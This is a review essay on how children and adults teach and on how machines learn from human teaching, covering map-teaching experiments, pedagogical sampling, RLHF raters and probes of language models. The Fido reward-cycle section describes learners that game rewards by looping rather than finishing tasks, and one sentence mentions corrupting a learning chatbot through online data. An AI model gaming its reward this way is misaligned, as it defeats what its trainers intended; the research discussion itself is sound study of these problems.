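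Some of their evidence comes from studies in which American children didn't seem to care what the learner knew. Children aged three to six could say which of two puppets had never seen a game, but were no more likely to teach that puppet than the one who could already play. In another study, children preferred to tell a fact to the more knowledgeable of two people, even when that person had said she already knew it. These studies tested whom children teach, not how they choose what to show, and some of the children may have been showing off.

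Brandl and colleagues also cite an experiment by Angela Davis-Unger and Stephanie Carlson, who taught a board game to children aged three and a half to five and a half and asked them to teach it to an adult. Theory of mind and executive function both predicted how well the children taught, but executive function predicted it better. The study's measures make this comparison less decisive. The executive function score combined five tasks and the theory of mind score only three, and scores based on more tasks tend to be more reliable. The researchers also judged teaching partly by how long it lasted and how many strategies the child used, and a child could do well on both without fitting the lesson to the learner.

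Brandl and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that tests of theory of mind also require executive function. A study that measures only theory of mind may therefore attribute to it an effect of executive function. This problem applies to correlational findings such as those in *The influence of children's theory of mind and sibling relationship quality*, where Chinese children who scored higher on theory of mind used more cognitive strategies and gave more positive feedback when teaching a sibling.

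Their most distinctive evidence is cross-cultural. In rural Vanuatu, children up to about age eight taught a game to another child mainly by giving short commands and letting the learner join in. Verbal explanations became common only from age nine, whereas in industrialised societies they dominate by five. At every age tested, most of the Vanuatu children also took having taught someone as proof that the person had learned. Schooling seems to change how adults teach, too. Quechua caregivers in Peru traditionally teach by silent demonstration, but those with more years of school use more verbal instruction.

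Most of this is compatible with inferential social learning, which doesn't depend on an inborn ability to teach. A child who picks up from her parents the habit of asking what a learner already knows is still reasoning about the learner. But the two accounts disagree about how much everyday teaching involves such reasoning. A parent who sends a child to fetch a tool is teaching, in the biologists' sense, if the errand helps him learn. She needs some idea of what he can manage, but perhaps none of what he believes. Brandl and colleagues accept that people in industrialised societies often do represent their pupils' mental states. But most experiments on how teachers choose examples were done in those societies, so they can't show how common such reasoning is elsewhere.

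### Natural pedagogy and its critics

Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy concerns the learner's side of teaching. They propose that infants inherit a "well-organised package of biases, tendencies and skills" that prepares them to be taught. Suppose a mother catches her baby's eye, says his name in a sing-song voice, turns to a hairbrush and brushes her hair. The eye contact and the voice signal that she is communicating with him. This makes him more likely to look where she looks, and to take what he sees as a general fact about hairbrushes instead of something specific to his mother at that moment.

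In natural pedagogy, a baby doesn't have to consider what his mother knows or what else she might have shown him. Csibra and Gergely have denied that natural pedagogy depends on theory of mind, but Heyes (2016) points out in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy* that they also describe infants as inferring and conceiving things. She reads those words as a convenient description of what the mechanisms are for, and takes the mechanisms themselves to be simple.

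Heyes asks whether infants really have each component, whether they inherit it, and whether it evolved for teaching. Newborns look longer at faces that are looking straight at them. But in those studies the direct gaze also made the picture more face-like, for example because the dark irises looked larger, so the babies may just have preferred faces. Four-month-olds sometimes look longer at averted eyes. Iguanas, lemurs and chickens also respond differently to direct and averted gaze.

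Infants also enjoy things that respond to them, as when a mother is quiet while the baby babbles and answers when he stops. Csibra and Gergely argued that this preference must serve learning rather than bonding, because birds bond with their mothers without it. Later experiments did find such a preference in birds. Newly hatched bobwhite quail were more likely to approach a maternal call if it had previously answered their own distress calls. Hearing another species' call in response to their distress calls was enough to overcome their normal preference for their own species' call. Newborns do prefer the sing-song voice, but this may be because it is high-pitched and their hearing matures first for high frequencies.

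Heyes concludes that infants inherit general tendencies to bond with people and learn from them, and that experience in a particular culture turns these into a readiness to be taught. She calls this cultural pedagogy.

Csibra and Gergely expect a child's response to a demonstration to depend on the adult's signals, Heyes expects it to depend on the child's history with adults, and Gweon expects it to depend on what the adult knows, wants and was free to show. The interrupted lesson in the museum favours Gweon's account over a theory based on signals alone. But the children who saw it were at least four, old enough to have learned from experience that an interrupted adult may have more to show, so the result is also compatible with Heyes's view. Direct teaching affected imitation differently in American and Yucatec Mayan infants, which fits Heyes's view better than it fits an inborn readiness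 to learn from teaching.

Heyes and Gweon also differ over trust. Heyes credits natural pedagogy with the insight that passing on culture takes "blind trust" as well as imitation. But six-year-olds who explored more after finding that a teacher had left something out weren't trusting blindly. Heyes and Gweon could both be right if trust becomes more discriminating with age.

### Teaching a route through a map

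These arguments show that teaching *could* work without much theory of mind. In *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* (2025), Sevan Harootonian, Thomas Griffiths, Yael Niv and Mark Ho tested whether people who can reason about a learner actually do so. *Nature Human Behaviour* has accepted the paper (Niv Lab, 2026).

The teacher sees a map of circles joined by lines, and each circle is worth some points. A learner starts at the top and moves down to an endpoint, collecting points. The learner can see all the points but knows only some of the lines, and takes the best route it knows. The teacher sees every line and the route the learner took, but not which lines the learner knows. She may then reveal one line, and the learner plans again. Participants played the teacher and didn't know that the learner was a computer program.

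Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, set out the strategies they compared. A teacher who reasons about the learner gives each line *x* the score

$$U(x)=\sum_{K}P(K\mid \text{route})\,\big[V(K\cup\{x\})-V(K)\big]$$

Here *K* is a set of lines that the learner might know, and *V*(*K*) is the most points the learner could earn with them, so the bracket is the number of points that revealing *x* would add. The teacher works out the probability of each *K* by inverse planning, asking which gaps in knowledge would make this route look best to the learner.

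For example, in a small made-up map, one line leads from the start to a left circle and another to a right circle, each worth 1 point. The left circle leads to endpoints worth 1 and 3, and the right circle to an endpoint worth 4. The learner goes left and finishes at the endpoint worth 1, for a total of 2 points.

The learner must not know the line from the left circle to the 3, or it would have taken that line. It also can't know both lines of the right-hand route, which is worth 5. It may know the first of them, the second or neither. If these three cases are equally likely, revealing either line completes the route a third of the time, so the expected gain is a third of 3 points, or 1 point. Revealing the line to the 3 certainly gains 2 points.

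| How the teacher scores a line | Line she reveals | Learner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Points it would add for this learner | Left circle to the 3 | 2 |
| Points in the two circles it joins | Right circle to the 4 | 1 |
| Most points available from that line onwards | Start to the right circle | 1 |

The second row is the reward heuristic, the simple rule that most interested Harootonian and colleagues. The third row represents a teacher who solves the map without considering that someone else has to use the answer. The researchers also tested a preference for lines near the bottom, a mixture of that preference and the reward heuristic, and weaker versions of the reasoning teacher. One weaker version checks only that the learner could have taken the route, without considering that it was the learner's best, and another ignores the route.

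On many maps, the strategies lead teachers to reveal the same line. If the endpoint worth 3 were worth 6, for example, a teacher using the reward heuristic would reveal the same line as one who thought about the learner.

In the first experiment, people taught on 20 maps and their mirror images, with a new learner each time and no feedback. Their average scores formed two clusters, the higher consistent with reasoning about the learner and the lower with heuristics. An earlier report, *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* (Harootonian, Niv and colleagues, 2024), described teachers as combining the two strategies and found that the most effective teachers used theory of mind. A workshop version from the same year emphasized differences between people more.

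The later experiments changed which strategy people used. Some people trained on maps where the reward heuristic agreed with the reasoning teacher, and others on maps where it gave much worse advice. Everyone then taught on five more maps where the heuristic gave bad advice. Those who had trained on maps where the two agreed relied on the heuristic more and taught worse. In the third experiment, before choosing a line to reveal, some people had to mark three lines that the learner probably didn't know. They taught better, and continued to after the researchers removed the extra step. Marking the three lines attached to the most points made people use the heuristic more.

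It's surprising that training had an effect, since participants never learned how their lessons turned out. Perhaps, on maps where the heuristic and reasoning about the learner gave the same answer, people who reasoned noticed that the answer was always a line with many points attached, and stopped reasoning. On the other maps, following the heuristic may have meant choosing lines the learner had plainly just used, which would have made it obvious that the heuristic wasn't working.

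Harootonian and colleagues interpret the results as people avoiding mental effort, but the marking task doesn't establish this. The task may have given people a new idea instead of making a familiar one easier to use. The version of the instructions written for language models includes a worked example explaining that a learner who had known about a better line would have taken it. If people saw something similar, some may have understood for the first time what they could infer from the learner's route.

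### Learners who take opinions at face value

People also simplify when they learn from others. *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (Fränken, Valentin and colleagues, 2024) asked players to work out which of two planets they had landed on. Two thirds of the fish on Planet Blue are blue and one third are red, and Planet Red has the reverse. Over ten rounds, players occasionally caught a fish that only they could see, and they could also see the opinions of other players on the same planet.

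Suppose Ben catches a blue fish and says the planet is probably blue. Cara has caught nothing, but she sees his answer and agrees. A third player who treats them as two independent witnesses will count two blue fish and conclude that Planet Blue is 80% likely. There was only one fish, so the right answer is 67%.

In three experiments, Fränken and colleagues compared people's inferences with three models. In the first, people ignore others' opinions. In the second, they take those opinions at face value, and in the third, the rational model, they correct for who heard what from whom. Most people's inferences were closest to the face-value model, even when they knew who could see whose opinions. In earlier studies, people's judgments did track the rational model when sources depended on each other, so people seem able to make the correction but often don't.

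This is a problem for the idea that everyday social learning follows the ideal models closely. It's less of a problem for the idea that people reason about minds at all, because even the face-value model works backwards from an opinion to the evidence its owner must have seen. It leaves out a second step, about where that person's opinion came from. Taking that step can also backfire, since simulated learners who assumed that their peers were rational made systematic errors when they learned from what real people had said.

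### What the framework can concede

Defenders of inferential social learning can reply that its equations describe teachers' choices rather than their mental steps. A teacher who finds the right example by a shortcut fits the equations as well as one who reasons it out. This reply works when the shortcut and the reasoning lead to the same lesson. It doesn't account for people who revealed a worse line because they followed the reward heuristic, since the model predicts a different choice. The reply also makes the account less interesting, because Gweon claimed that an understanding of other minds guides teaching.

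A better reply is that people have both strategies. Harootonian and colleagues' results support this directly, and it would be surprising if a teacher giving the same lesson for the hundredth time worked everything out again. Children expect more than that, since most of those Bass and colleagues tested preferred a teacher who didn't repeat herself, but this preference doesn't show what teachers actually do. Activity in some mentalizing regions tracks the learner's belief, which suggests that at least some adults in a scanner were thinking about the learner.

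If people can use both strategies, one proposal is that they reason about minds when the benefit outweighs the effort. In the made-up map, reasoning about the learner earns 1 point more than the reward heuristic. If one map in ten is like that and the strategies agree on the rest, reasoning earns an average of only 0.1 points more per map. A teacher who finds the effort of reasoning as bad as losing 0.2 points per map should use the heuristic.

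In *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026) worked out a version of this trade-off for predicting behaviour. In their simulations, an item goes into one of three boxes, an actor may or may not see where, and the item may later move without the actor noticing. An observer who knows where the item is must predict which box the actor will choose. In one setting, the actor sees the hiding 20% of the time and the item moves 5% of the time, so the actor has an out-of-date belief in only 1% of cases. An observer with little mental capacity therefore does best in that setting by tracking only what the actor knows.

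That observer makes some odd mistakes. If someone secretly takes the item out and puts it back in the same box, the observer stops treating the actor as knowledgeable and expects a random choice. Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques fail in the same situation. Observers with more capacity often used a mixed strategy, tracking knowledge by default and working out what the actor believed only when necessary. Quillien and Taylor-Davies suggest that human adults do the same, and cite evidence that people judge what someone knows at least as fast as what she believes.

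In the map experiments, the learner has gaps in its knowledge but no false beliefs, because every line it knows is real. A teacher can therefore get a perfect score just by tracking which facts the learner lacks. This is still reasoning about a mind, but it takes less effort than reasoning about the content of beliefs, and it wouldn't have exposed the spelling theory. If the effort-saving account is right, teachers probably think more about the content of beliefs in subjects where misconceptions are common, such as physics, than in subjects where beginners mostly know nothing, but nobody has shown this for teaching.

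### Experiments that could separate the positions

The effort-saving account can explain almost anything if researchers infer how much effort thinking takes from the strategy people chose. It makes predictions that could turn out false only if researchers vary the effort and rewards directly. In the map task, they could pay some teachers much more for the learner's points and give others only a few seconds per map. If teachers use heuristics to save effort, higher pay should make them reason about the learner more, and time pressure should make them do it less. If it never occurred to teachers that the route reveals what the learner knows, extra pay should do little, but one good hint should help a lot.

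A teacher can score well by following a clever rule, without reasoning about the learner's mind. Harootonian and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for language models and suggest tests that would also work for people, such as maps on which familiar shortcuts fail and learners who plan in unusual ways. If a teacher knows that a learner never takes a diagonal line when it can go straight down, the learner's failure to use a valuable diagonal gives little evidence of whether it knows the line. A teacher who is modelling the learner should therefore change her advice, unlike one who has picked up a pattern linking routes to good answers. Giving some learners a false belief, such as a belief in a line that isn't there, would test whether teachers track more than gaps in learners' knowledge.

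Another experiment could separate a cue from what it normally indicates, as the meerkat recordings did. Brandl and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which five-year-olds spent longer at the important places in a game when they thought the learner was a toddler than when they thought it was another five-year-old. The children may have worked out what a toddler would miss, or they may have a rule about going slowly for younger children. Researchers could tell them that the toddler has played the game many times and that the five-year-old learner has never seen it. Children who reason about what the learner knows should then slow down for the five-year-old.

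To test natural pedagogy, researchers would need to vary the adult's signals, such as eye contact and a special voice, separately from the adult's knowledge. They would need to include infants from communities where adults rarely address babies and from communities where they do so constantly. If Csibra and Gergely are right, the signals should matter in both kinds of community from the start. Heyes would expect their effect on learning to grow with experience of being taught. On Gweon's account, infants who understand who knows what will discount a friendly adult who has never seen the toy. Testing the cultural account of teaching itself would take longer. Researchers could randomly assign children to several months of lessons by explanation or by joining in, and then watch how they teach a younger child something new.

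## Machines that learn from human teaching

Many AI systems learn from data that people produce, such as labels for pictures, demonstrations of tasks and ratings of answers. In 2023, Gweon and colleagues proposed that machines should treat these people as teachers. A machine that considered what its teachers knew, what they wanted and whom they thought they were addressing could learn more from less data and give less weight to bad data.

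Their first example is a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge with San Francisco behind it. Someone might label the picture "bridge" because they don't recognize the bridge, because the label is for a small child, or because the form allows only one word. A machine that ignores these possibilities could take the label as a sign that the picture shows some other bridge. That inference would be reasonable only if the labeller knew the name and was free to use it, much as the museum child's inference depended on what the adult knew and was free to show.

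Demonstrations vary in the same way. A professional cleaner and a novice will clean a bedroom differently, and either might do it differently for a watching robot. But the people who labelled the best-known image datasets got minimal instructions and knew little about how their labels would be used. Gweon and colleagues consider this both a strength and a weakness, because the labels are consistent but contain little of the variation in people's intentions that a machine would need to learn about. They recommend collecting data from people with a wider range of knowledge and purposes.

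One example of a command that a robot could misread comes from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's *The Book of Why*. A robot starts vacuuming while its owner is trying to nap, and he says "don't do that again!" A robot that took this as a ban on vacuuming would never vacuum again. A socially intelligent robot would infer that he wants to sleep and that the noise is keeping him awake, so it would stop and finish the job when he was up or out. His earlier behaviour could support this inference, because if he objected to vacuuming in general, he would probably have complained when the robot vacuumed while he was awake.

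The robot also has to work out what "that" refers to, which could be vacuuming, making a noise or coming into the bedroom. Gweon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands how people interpret such commands. Their proposal therefore describes what a machine should be able to do, but not how to build one.

The same kind of reasoning could help a machine that learns continuously from the internet. If many people suddenly start using an unusual word, there may be breaking news, or someone may be trying to corrupt the system. The chatbot Tay didn't make this distinction, and Microsoft took it down soon after release because of what it had learned from online data.

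### Examples chosen at random and examples chosen to teach

Most machine learning methods assume that examples come from a process that ignores what would help the learner. A made-up case shows how this assumption can hinder learning. A machine has to learn which strings of letters fit a rule, and the rule is equally likely to be "at least three a's" or "at least six a's". A person may give it one string that fits, either aaa or aaaaaa, and she chooses aaaaaa.

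If the machine assumes weak sampling, it treats the string as chosen at random and then labelled truthfully. The string fits both rules, so the machine still gives each a 50% probability.

The machine can learn more if it assumes that a teacher chose the string. A teacher with the three-letter rule in mind could have given aaa, which would have ruled out the six-letter rule. With α at 1, she would choose aaaaaa only a third of the time, whereas a teacher with the six-letter rule would have to choose it. The machine should therefore be 75% sure of the six-letter rule, or 83% sure with α at 2.

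Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, tried this with examples from real people. They asked 40 online workers to teach a friend four rules for strings, such as "exactly five digits" or "ends in s". The workers saw the rules in plain English, not as the regular expressions programmers use. They could give as many examples as they liked of strings that fitted the rule and strings that didn't, and they gave between 1 and 13 for each rule.

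The examples were very different from a random sample. People often gave a string that fitted the rule and then changed it slightly so that it no longer did, such as 12345 and then 1234. When Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that were within two edits of each other, each set of examples contained 3.3 groups on average, compared with about 5 expected by chance. A group usually began with a string that fitted the rule. Most algorithms would ignore the order of the examples and the similarity between neighbouring examples, although both could help a learner see which feature matters.

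Ouyang and Frank then built two learners. One assumed weak sampling. The other expected examples from a teacher who chooses a set *c* for a rule *r* with probability

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(c\mid r)\propto\big[\pi(c)\,P_{\text{learner}}(r\mid c)\big]^{\alpha}$$

Here *P*<sub>learner</sub>(*r*|*c*) is how strongly the first learner would believe the rule after seeing the examples, and *π*(*c*) is higher for sets with fewer and shorter strings. The equation adds a preference for saving effort to the 2014 teacher's equation. The second learner used the teacher's probability of choosing the examples, given the rule, as the likelihood in Bayes's rule.

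In the best case, the second learner was 80% accurate and the first was 25% accurate. In the worst case, they did equally well, which happened whenever α was 1, the value that Shafto and colleagues had used. Ouyang and Frank suggest that real teachers may choose more carefully than that value implies.

This was an early and easy demonstration. The learners had to choose among only three candidate rules each time, so the first learner's 25% was worse than guessing. The second learner also needed examples of how people teach the wrong rules, which Ouyang and Frank had to collect separately. The calculation would have been far harder if it had to cover all possible rules. Human learners who saw the same examples did consider other rules, and some thought the five digits had to be in increasing order.

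The workers mislabelled 6.6% of their examples. Ouyang and Frank suspect that such errors could be particularly damaging to a machine that assumes its teacher chose every example to help it learn.

### Rewards as messages

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns which actions lead to the most reward over time. But people may use ratings and rewards to tell a learner something, so a machine may need to interpret them, as it would examples, rather than simply try to get more of them.

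*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to follow a path to the house without trampling the flowers. She rewards each step in the right direction. If Fido takes each reward to mean "that was correct", he soon learns the route. If he only wants rewards, he can collect more of them by walking back and forth on the path.

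Suppose she gives him one point for every step towards the house and takes away half a point for every step back. If the path is four steps long and he goes straight home, he earns 4 points. If he first steps forward and back 20 times, he earns 14. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle. The owner can prevent it by rewarding him only when he enters the house, or by taking away at least as many points for a step back as she gives for a step forward.

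In the first experiment, people watched virtual dogs make single moves on a small grid and responded to each move with anything from a mild shock to a few treats. Of the 39 people in the analysis, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle. Cycles that passed through the flowerbeds counted only if the person thought a dog would find them worthwhile overall. The result was nearly the same whether the feedback options were all physical, such as a shock or a biscuit, or all verbal.

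About two fifths of the people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. A similar number rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house. This second group may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go, but a reward-seeking dog could have kept earning rewards by walking back and forth forever.

People didn't correct this when they saw it happen. In three later experiments with 180 people each, participants trained a virtual dog or child that learned from their feedback. Some of the learners interpreted the feedback as a message about which moves were correct, while others tried to maximize it. People could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but they had much more trouble getting the second kind to finish the route. When the learner exploited the rewards for intermediate steps, people didn't reduce those rewards and sometimes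 increased them. Learners that were better at maximizing reward generally learned the intended task less well.

In simulations, a teacher could train every kind of learner by giving a large reward for entering the house and none for the steps before it. So the participants' difficulty came from how they used rewards. They seem to have expected a learner who would try to infer what they meant.

People also seem to interpret punishment this way when they receive it. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that if a harmless punishment gets a message across, people expect it to work as well as a harmful one.

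### What a score leaves out

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a common version, raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Gweon and colleagues point out that a rater is both a learner, who reads and judges the answers, and a teacher, whose judgment will change the model.

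People adjust their feedback to the recipient and the purpose. A teacher may praise a beginner's essay that she would criticize if a professional had written it. A machine that receives only the two scores could learn to ignore the quality of the writing. Raters also have different standards. Suppose a strict rater gives her favourite answer 6 out of 10, and a lenient one gives his least favourite 7. A machine that compares these scores directly will rate the second answer higher. Asking each rater to rank several answers instead of scoring them avoids this problem.

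A ranking doesn't include the rater's reason. A rater might reject an explanation of photosynthesis because it used too much chemistry for the seven-year-old it was meant for. The machine could learn to simplify its explanations for young children, to avoid chemistry, or to write shorter answers. With enough comparisons, it may find the right pattern if the request mentioned the child's age. But if the rater knew something that isn't in the text, more ratings of the same kind may not help. Gweon and colleagues suggest that a machine that understood raters' intentions could learn from a few "best" and "worst" examples chosen by a rater, and could rely more on some raters than on others.

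The experiments with Fido don't show that language models suffer from positive reward cycles. Participants in those experiments rewarded single steps, whereas raters usually judge a whole answer, which leaves less opportunity to collect rewards without finishing the task. The second model also makes a simple kind of inference about raters, since it is trained to find a pattern that explains their choices, but it doesn't represent why a particular person made a particular choice.

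### When nobody was teaching

A machine that looks for a message in everything people do will sometimes infer one they didn't intend. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) asks whether it is worse to assume that someone is teaching when she isn't or to fail to notice when she is.

In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it isn't, she stays on the pavement. If it is, and she only wants to reach the goal, she is equally likely to take either route. But if she wants to teach the robot that the grass is allowed, she always walks on it.

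Suppose the robot initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be forbidden or allowed, then sees her take the pavement. If it assumes she is just walking, it should be two thirds sure that the grass is forbidden. If it assumes she is teaching, it should be certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if she could. But if she is in fact just walking and the grass is allowed, a robot that assumes she is teaching will be wrongly certain half the time that the grass is forbidden.

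To see what each mistake costs, suppose the robot gains 3 points by cutting across the grass if that is allowed, loses 1 point if it isn't, and gets nothing for using the pavement. These are its average scores:

| | Person is just walking | Person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes she is just walking | 1 | 1 |
| Robot assumes she is teaching | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The robot does best when it correctly assumes teaching and worst when it wrongly assumes it. Milli and Dragan proved that this ordering holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff, although some scores may be equal. The proof has three steps. First, with a teacher, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as one that expects ordinary behaviour, because it has adapted to her. Second, the robot that expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching,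 because the teacher chooses her actions to help that robot. Third, with someone who isn't teaching, that robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching.

The theorem compares two mistakes, but a designer choosing between the assumptions also needs to know how often people teach. With the scores in the table, the robot should assume teaching if more than a third of the people it watches are teaching. If crossing permitted grass were worth 4 points instead of 3, that threshold would rise to half.

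Milli and Dragan then tested both assumptions on data from Ho and colleagues' earlier experiment with coloured tiles, in which some people just crossed a grid and others showed a partner which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, wrongly assuming that someone was teaching did more harm than failing to recognise teaching. But the robot that assumed ordinary behaviour did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In simulations, by contrast, where the teachers behaved exactly as the model expected, the robot that assumed teaching had done clearly better.

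Part of the explanation is that people don't all teach alike. Only 70% of the demonstrators fit the teaching model better than the model of ordinary behaviour. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's hardly changed. Since the robot that assumed teaching was still more accurate, real demonstrators must also have departed from the teaching model in ways the researchers hadn't identified.

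### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried giving the robot a more accurate model of people, a mixture of the two models. The mixture predicted the demonstrators' behaviour much better than either model did alone, but the robot's inferences didn't improve.

They also proved that a better model of behaviour can make a robot's inferences worse. Their proof is abstract, but its numbers can be applied to a robot that has to work out who wants tea and who wants coffee. Of three people who want tea, two look at the kettle and one shrugs. Of six who want coffee, four look at the coffee pot and two shrug. The first model correctly predicts that people who want coffee look at the pot two thirds of the time and shrug one third of the time. The second reverses these two figures. Both models are right about the people who want tea.

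A look at the kettle or the pot reveals the answer under both models, so their results differ only for the shrugs. If the robot starts out thinking that tea and coffee are equally likely, the accurate model leaves it at 50% after every shrug. The inaccurate model makes it two thirds sure of coffee, which is the right answer for two of the three people who shrugged. The probability of getting all nine people right is 12.5% with the accurate model and 14.8% with the inaccurate one.

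The inaccurate model does better here because its error offsets the robot's mistaken initial assumption that people are equally likely to want coffee or tea. In fact, twice as many want coffee. If the robot started with the right proportions, the accurate model would do better, with 14.8% against 12.8%. This makes the example less paradoxical, but the practical difficulty remains because a designer seldom knows that all the robot's other assumptions are correct.

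Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate models of teachers. Later research has tried this. In the 2026 card-sorting study, for instance, a learner that told people what it was unsure about got more informative examples from them. With this approach, the machine relies less on guessing whether a person is teaching, because it changes what that person does.

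The danger also depends on the kind of data. Someone who walks across a lawn has her own reason for choosing a route, so the route may contain no message. Someone who presses a button marked "good dog" gets nothing from it except its effect on the dog. A machine should therefore look more readily for a message in feedback than in ordinary behaviour, although a bored rater rushing to finish may not mean much by her ratings either.

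### Language models that infer what people want

In 2021, few learning machines modeled the person teaching them. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, listed features that help children learn from a tutor and compared several families of artificial agents against the list. Agents designed for ordinary interactive reinforcement learning responded to social signals but didn't model the tutor, recognize when someone was teaching or infer what the tutor meant. Agents designed for inferential social learning did all three but lacked other abilities on the list, such as learning from only a few attempts.

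Language models have changed this, since they learn from vast amounts of text that people wrote for other people. Gweon and colleagues noted in 2023 that such models might learn to represent beliefs, desires and goals without being explicitly trained to.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found evidence of this for one kind of intention. In two otherwise identical messages, someone tells a model about a birdhouse she has made, saying in one that she is proud of it and asking in the other for blunt criticism. Kwon used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the two messages apart just before the model replied. The probe was right every time in all six main models, even on new wordings. A classifier that used only the words in the message did no better than chance on those wordings.

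By default, the models didn't always act on this information. Three of the six gave feedback to more than a third of the people who only wanted recognition. Kwon strengthened the relevant pattern of activity inside these models while they wrote their replies. In the smallest, this raised the share of replies that respected the person's wish from 65% to 98%, so the model could use the information. Giving it an explicit instruction had about the same effect.

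The probe worked almost as well on versions of two models that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. The models had therefore learned the distinction from ordinary text, as Gweon and colleagues had thought possible. Some models' habit of offering suggestions may have come from later training, but Kwon didn't test this.

The evidence is weaker when the person only hints at what she wants, such as by saying that the birdhouse is a birthday present for her mother or that it's going in her portfolio. The probe was then right 87% to 95% of the time, but guesses based on the words alone were right 65% of the time. All the models were also fairly small, because the method requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't allow for their most capable systems. The three models that already followed people's wishes most of the time included the largest of the six, so the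 failure may be less common in more capable models.

Inferring what someone wants from what she does seems to be harder. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested whether models could infer unstated preferences from demonstrations. The models correctly identified 52% of the preferences about a sequence of actions. After demonstrations in which someone always washed fruit before cutting it, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often skipped the brief washing step. Putting the preference into words before planning made the models less likely to forget it.

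The missed washing step resembles the nap problem. A person watching the demonstration would probably wonder why the demonstrator washed the fruit and conclude that washing it mattered. A model that responds mainly to the most noticeable objects is unlikely to give much weight to a few seconds at the sink.

### How people think machines learn

A person who teaches a machine also needs a model of the learner, because she can predict what the machine will conclude only from her own ideas about how it works. People have no evolved understanding of AI. Gweon and colleagues suggest that people build an "intuitive theory of AI" from what they already know about objects and living agents, and revise it with experience.

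Dietz, Outa and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of AI Mind*, tested one part of such a theory. They showed 57 adults videos of a man called Scotty talking to two characters, both named Paisia. The Paisias were women for some viewers and smart speakers for others. In his office, Scotty tells the first Paisia that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus". He then goes to the dining room and tells the second Paisia that it's "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". Back in the office, he asks the first Paisia to play his favourite song.

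A woman in the office can't know what Scotty said in the dining room, but two connected speakers can share what they've heard. Most adults made this distinction, expecting the first woman to play the first song and the first speaker to play the second. Having several connected speakers at home made no detectable difference to these expectations, so people may have learned elsewhere how the devices work.

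Dietz and colleagues then ran the same test with 131 children aged three to eight. By age five, children expected the two speakers to have separate beliefs, as two people would. There were some hints that this expectation was changing with age. But the children didn't answer as adults did, even though 80 of them had at least one smart speaker at home. A child who thinks this way might teach every speaker in the house the same thing, or correct one without realizing that she has changed them all.

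The adults' answer is right for connected speakers, but not for all AI. Someone who applies it to a chatbot may expect a new conversation to start with everything she said in the last one, but that depends on the chatbot having a memory feature that is switched on. People therefore need to know how a particular system works, as well as how machines differ from humans.

It is also easier to know what a machine has been told than how it learns. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied what people infer when they watch reinforcement learning. They interviewed nine people, then gave a questionnaire to 34 others. The second group watched a simulated cleaning robot learn to cross a room without breaking vases, and a simulated arm learn to push a box of medicine across a table. Each robot appeared in three videos, recorded early, midway and late in its training.

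Observers could tell roughly how much the robots had learned. They thought the cleaning robot was ahead at first and the arm was ahead later, which matched the robots' actual progress. They explained the robots' behavior in more human terms than the algorithms justified, describing what the robots wanted, knew and decided. Many said that the robots learned by trial and error or from feedback, which is broadly correct. But some credited them with reasoning, and one said that the cleaning robot had "split the room into four quadrants". Observers explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning in only eight cases, although all of them had read an introduction to the subject.

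The questions probably encouraged this, since Hilpert and colleagues asked what goals and knowledge the robot had and, in the interviews, what was going on in the agent's "brain". But people in the interviews also made a mistake that the questions hadn't suggested. They thought the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, when safety wasn't part of its reward. A teacher who believed this might see no need to reward careful behaviour, because she would think the agent already valued it.

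Nobody taught the robots in these studies, so the studies don't show that such beliefs lead to bad lessons. The experiments with Fido come closer, because people kept sending messages to learners that only collected rewards. Together, the studies suggest that people start by assuming a learning machine learns like a human and don't readily give up this assumption when it fails.

People attribute mental states to AI based partly on its behaviour and partly on their own expectations, and these attributions predict how much they trust it, according to *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), a review of research on how people and models represent mental states. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that the way someone introduces a model can also affect these attributions. A person who thinks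 of a chatbot as a companion may expect it to understand a hint that she would spell out for a search engine.

People can also predict machines fairly accurately. Gweon and colleagues cite studies in which people quickly formed reasonable expectations of how image-recognition systems would behave, even though the systems made surprising errors. Predicting what a machine will learn from a lesson may be harder. Someone who rates a language model's replies usually doesn't find out what the model learned from her ratings, so she has little chance to discover that it misinterpreted them.

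## Machines that teach and explain

A teacher has to predict what the learner will conclude, whether a person is teaching a machine or a machine is teaching a person. Gweon and colleagues suggested that machines able to make these predictions could explain an AI system's findings and help schoolteachers, who may understand each student well but don't have time to plan a separate lesson for each one.

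### A simulated teacher

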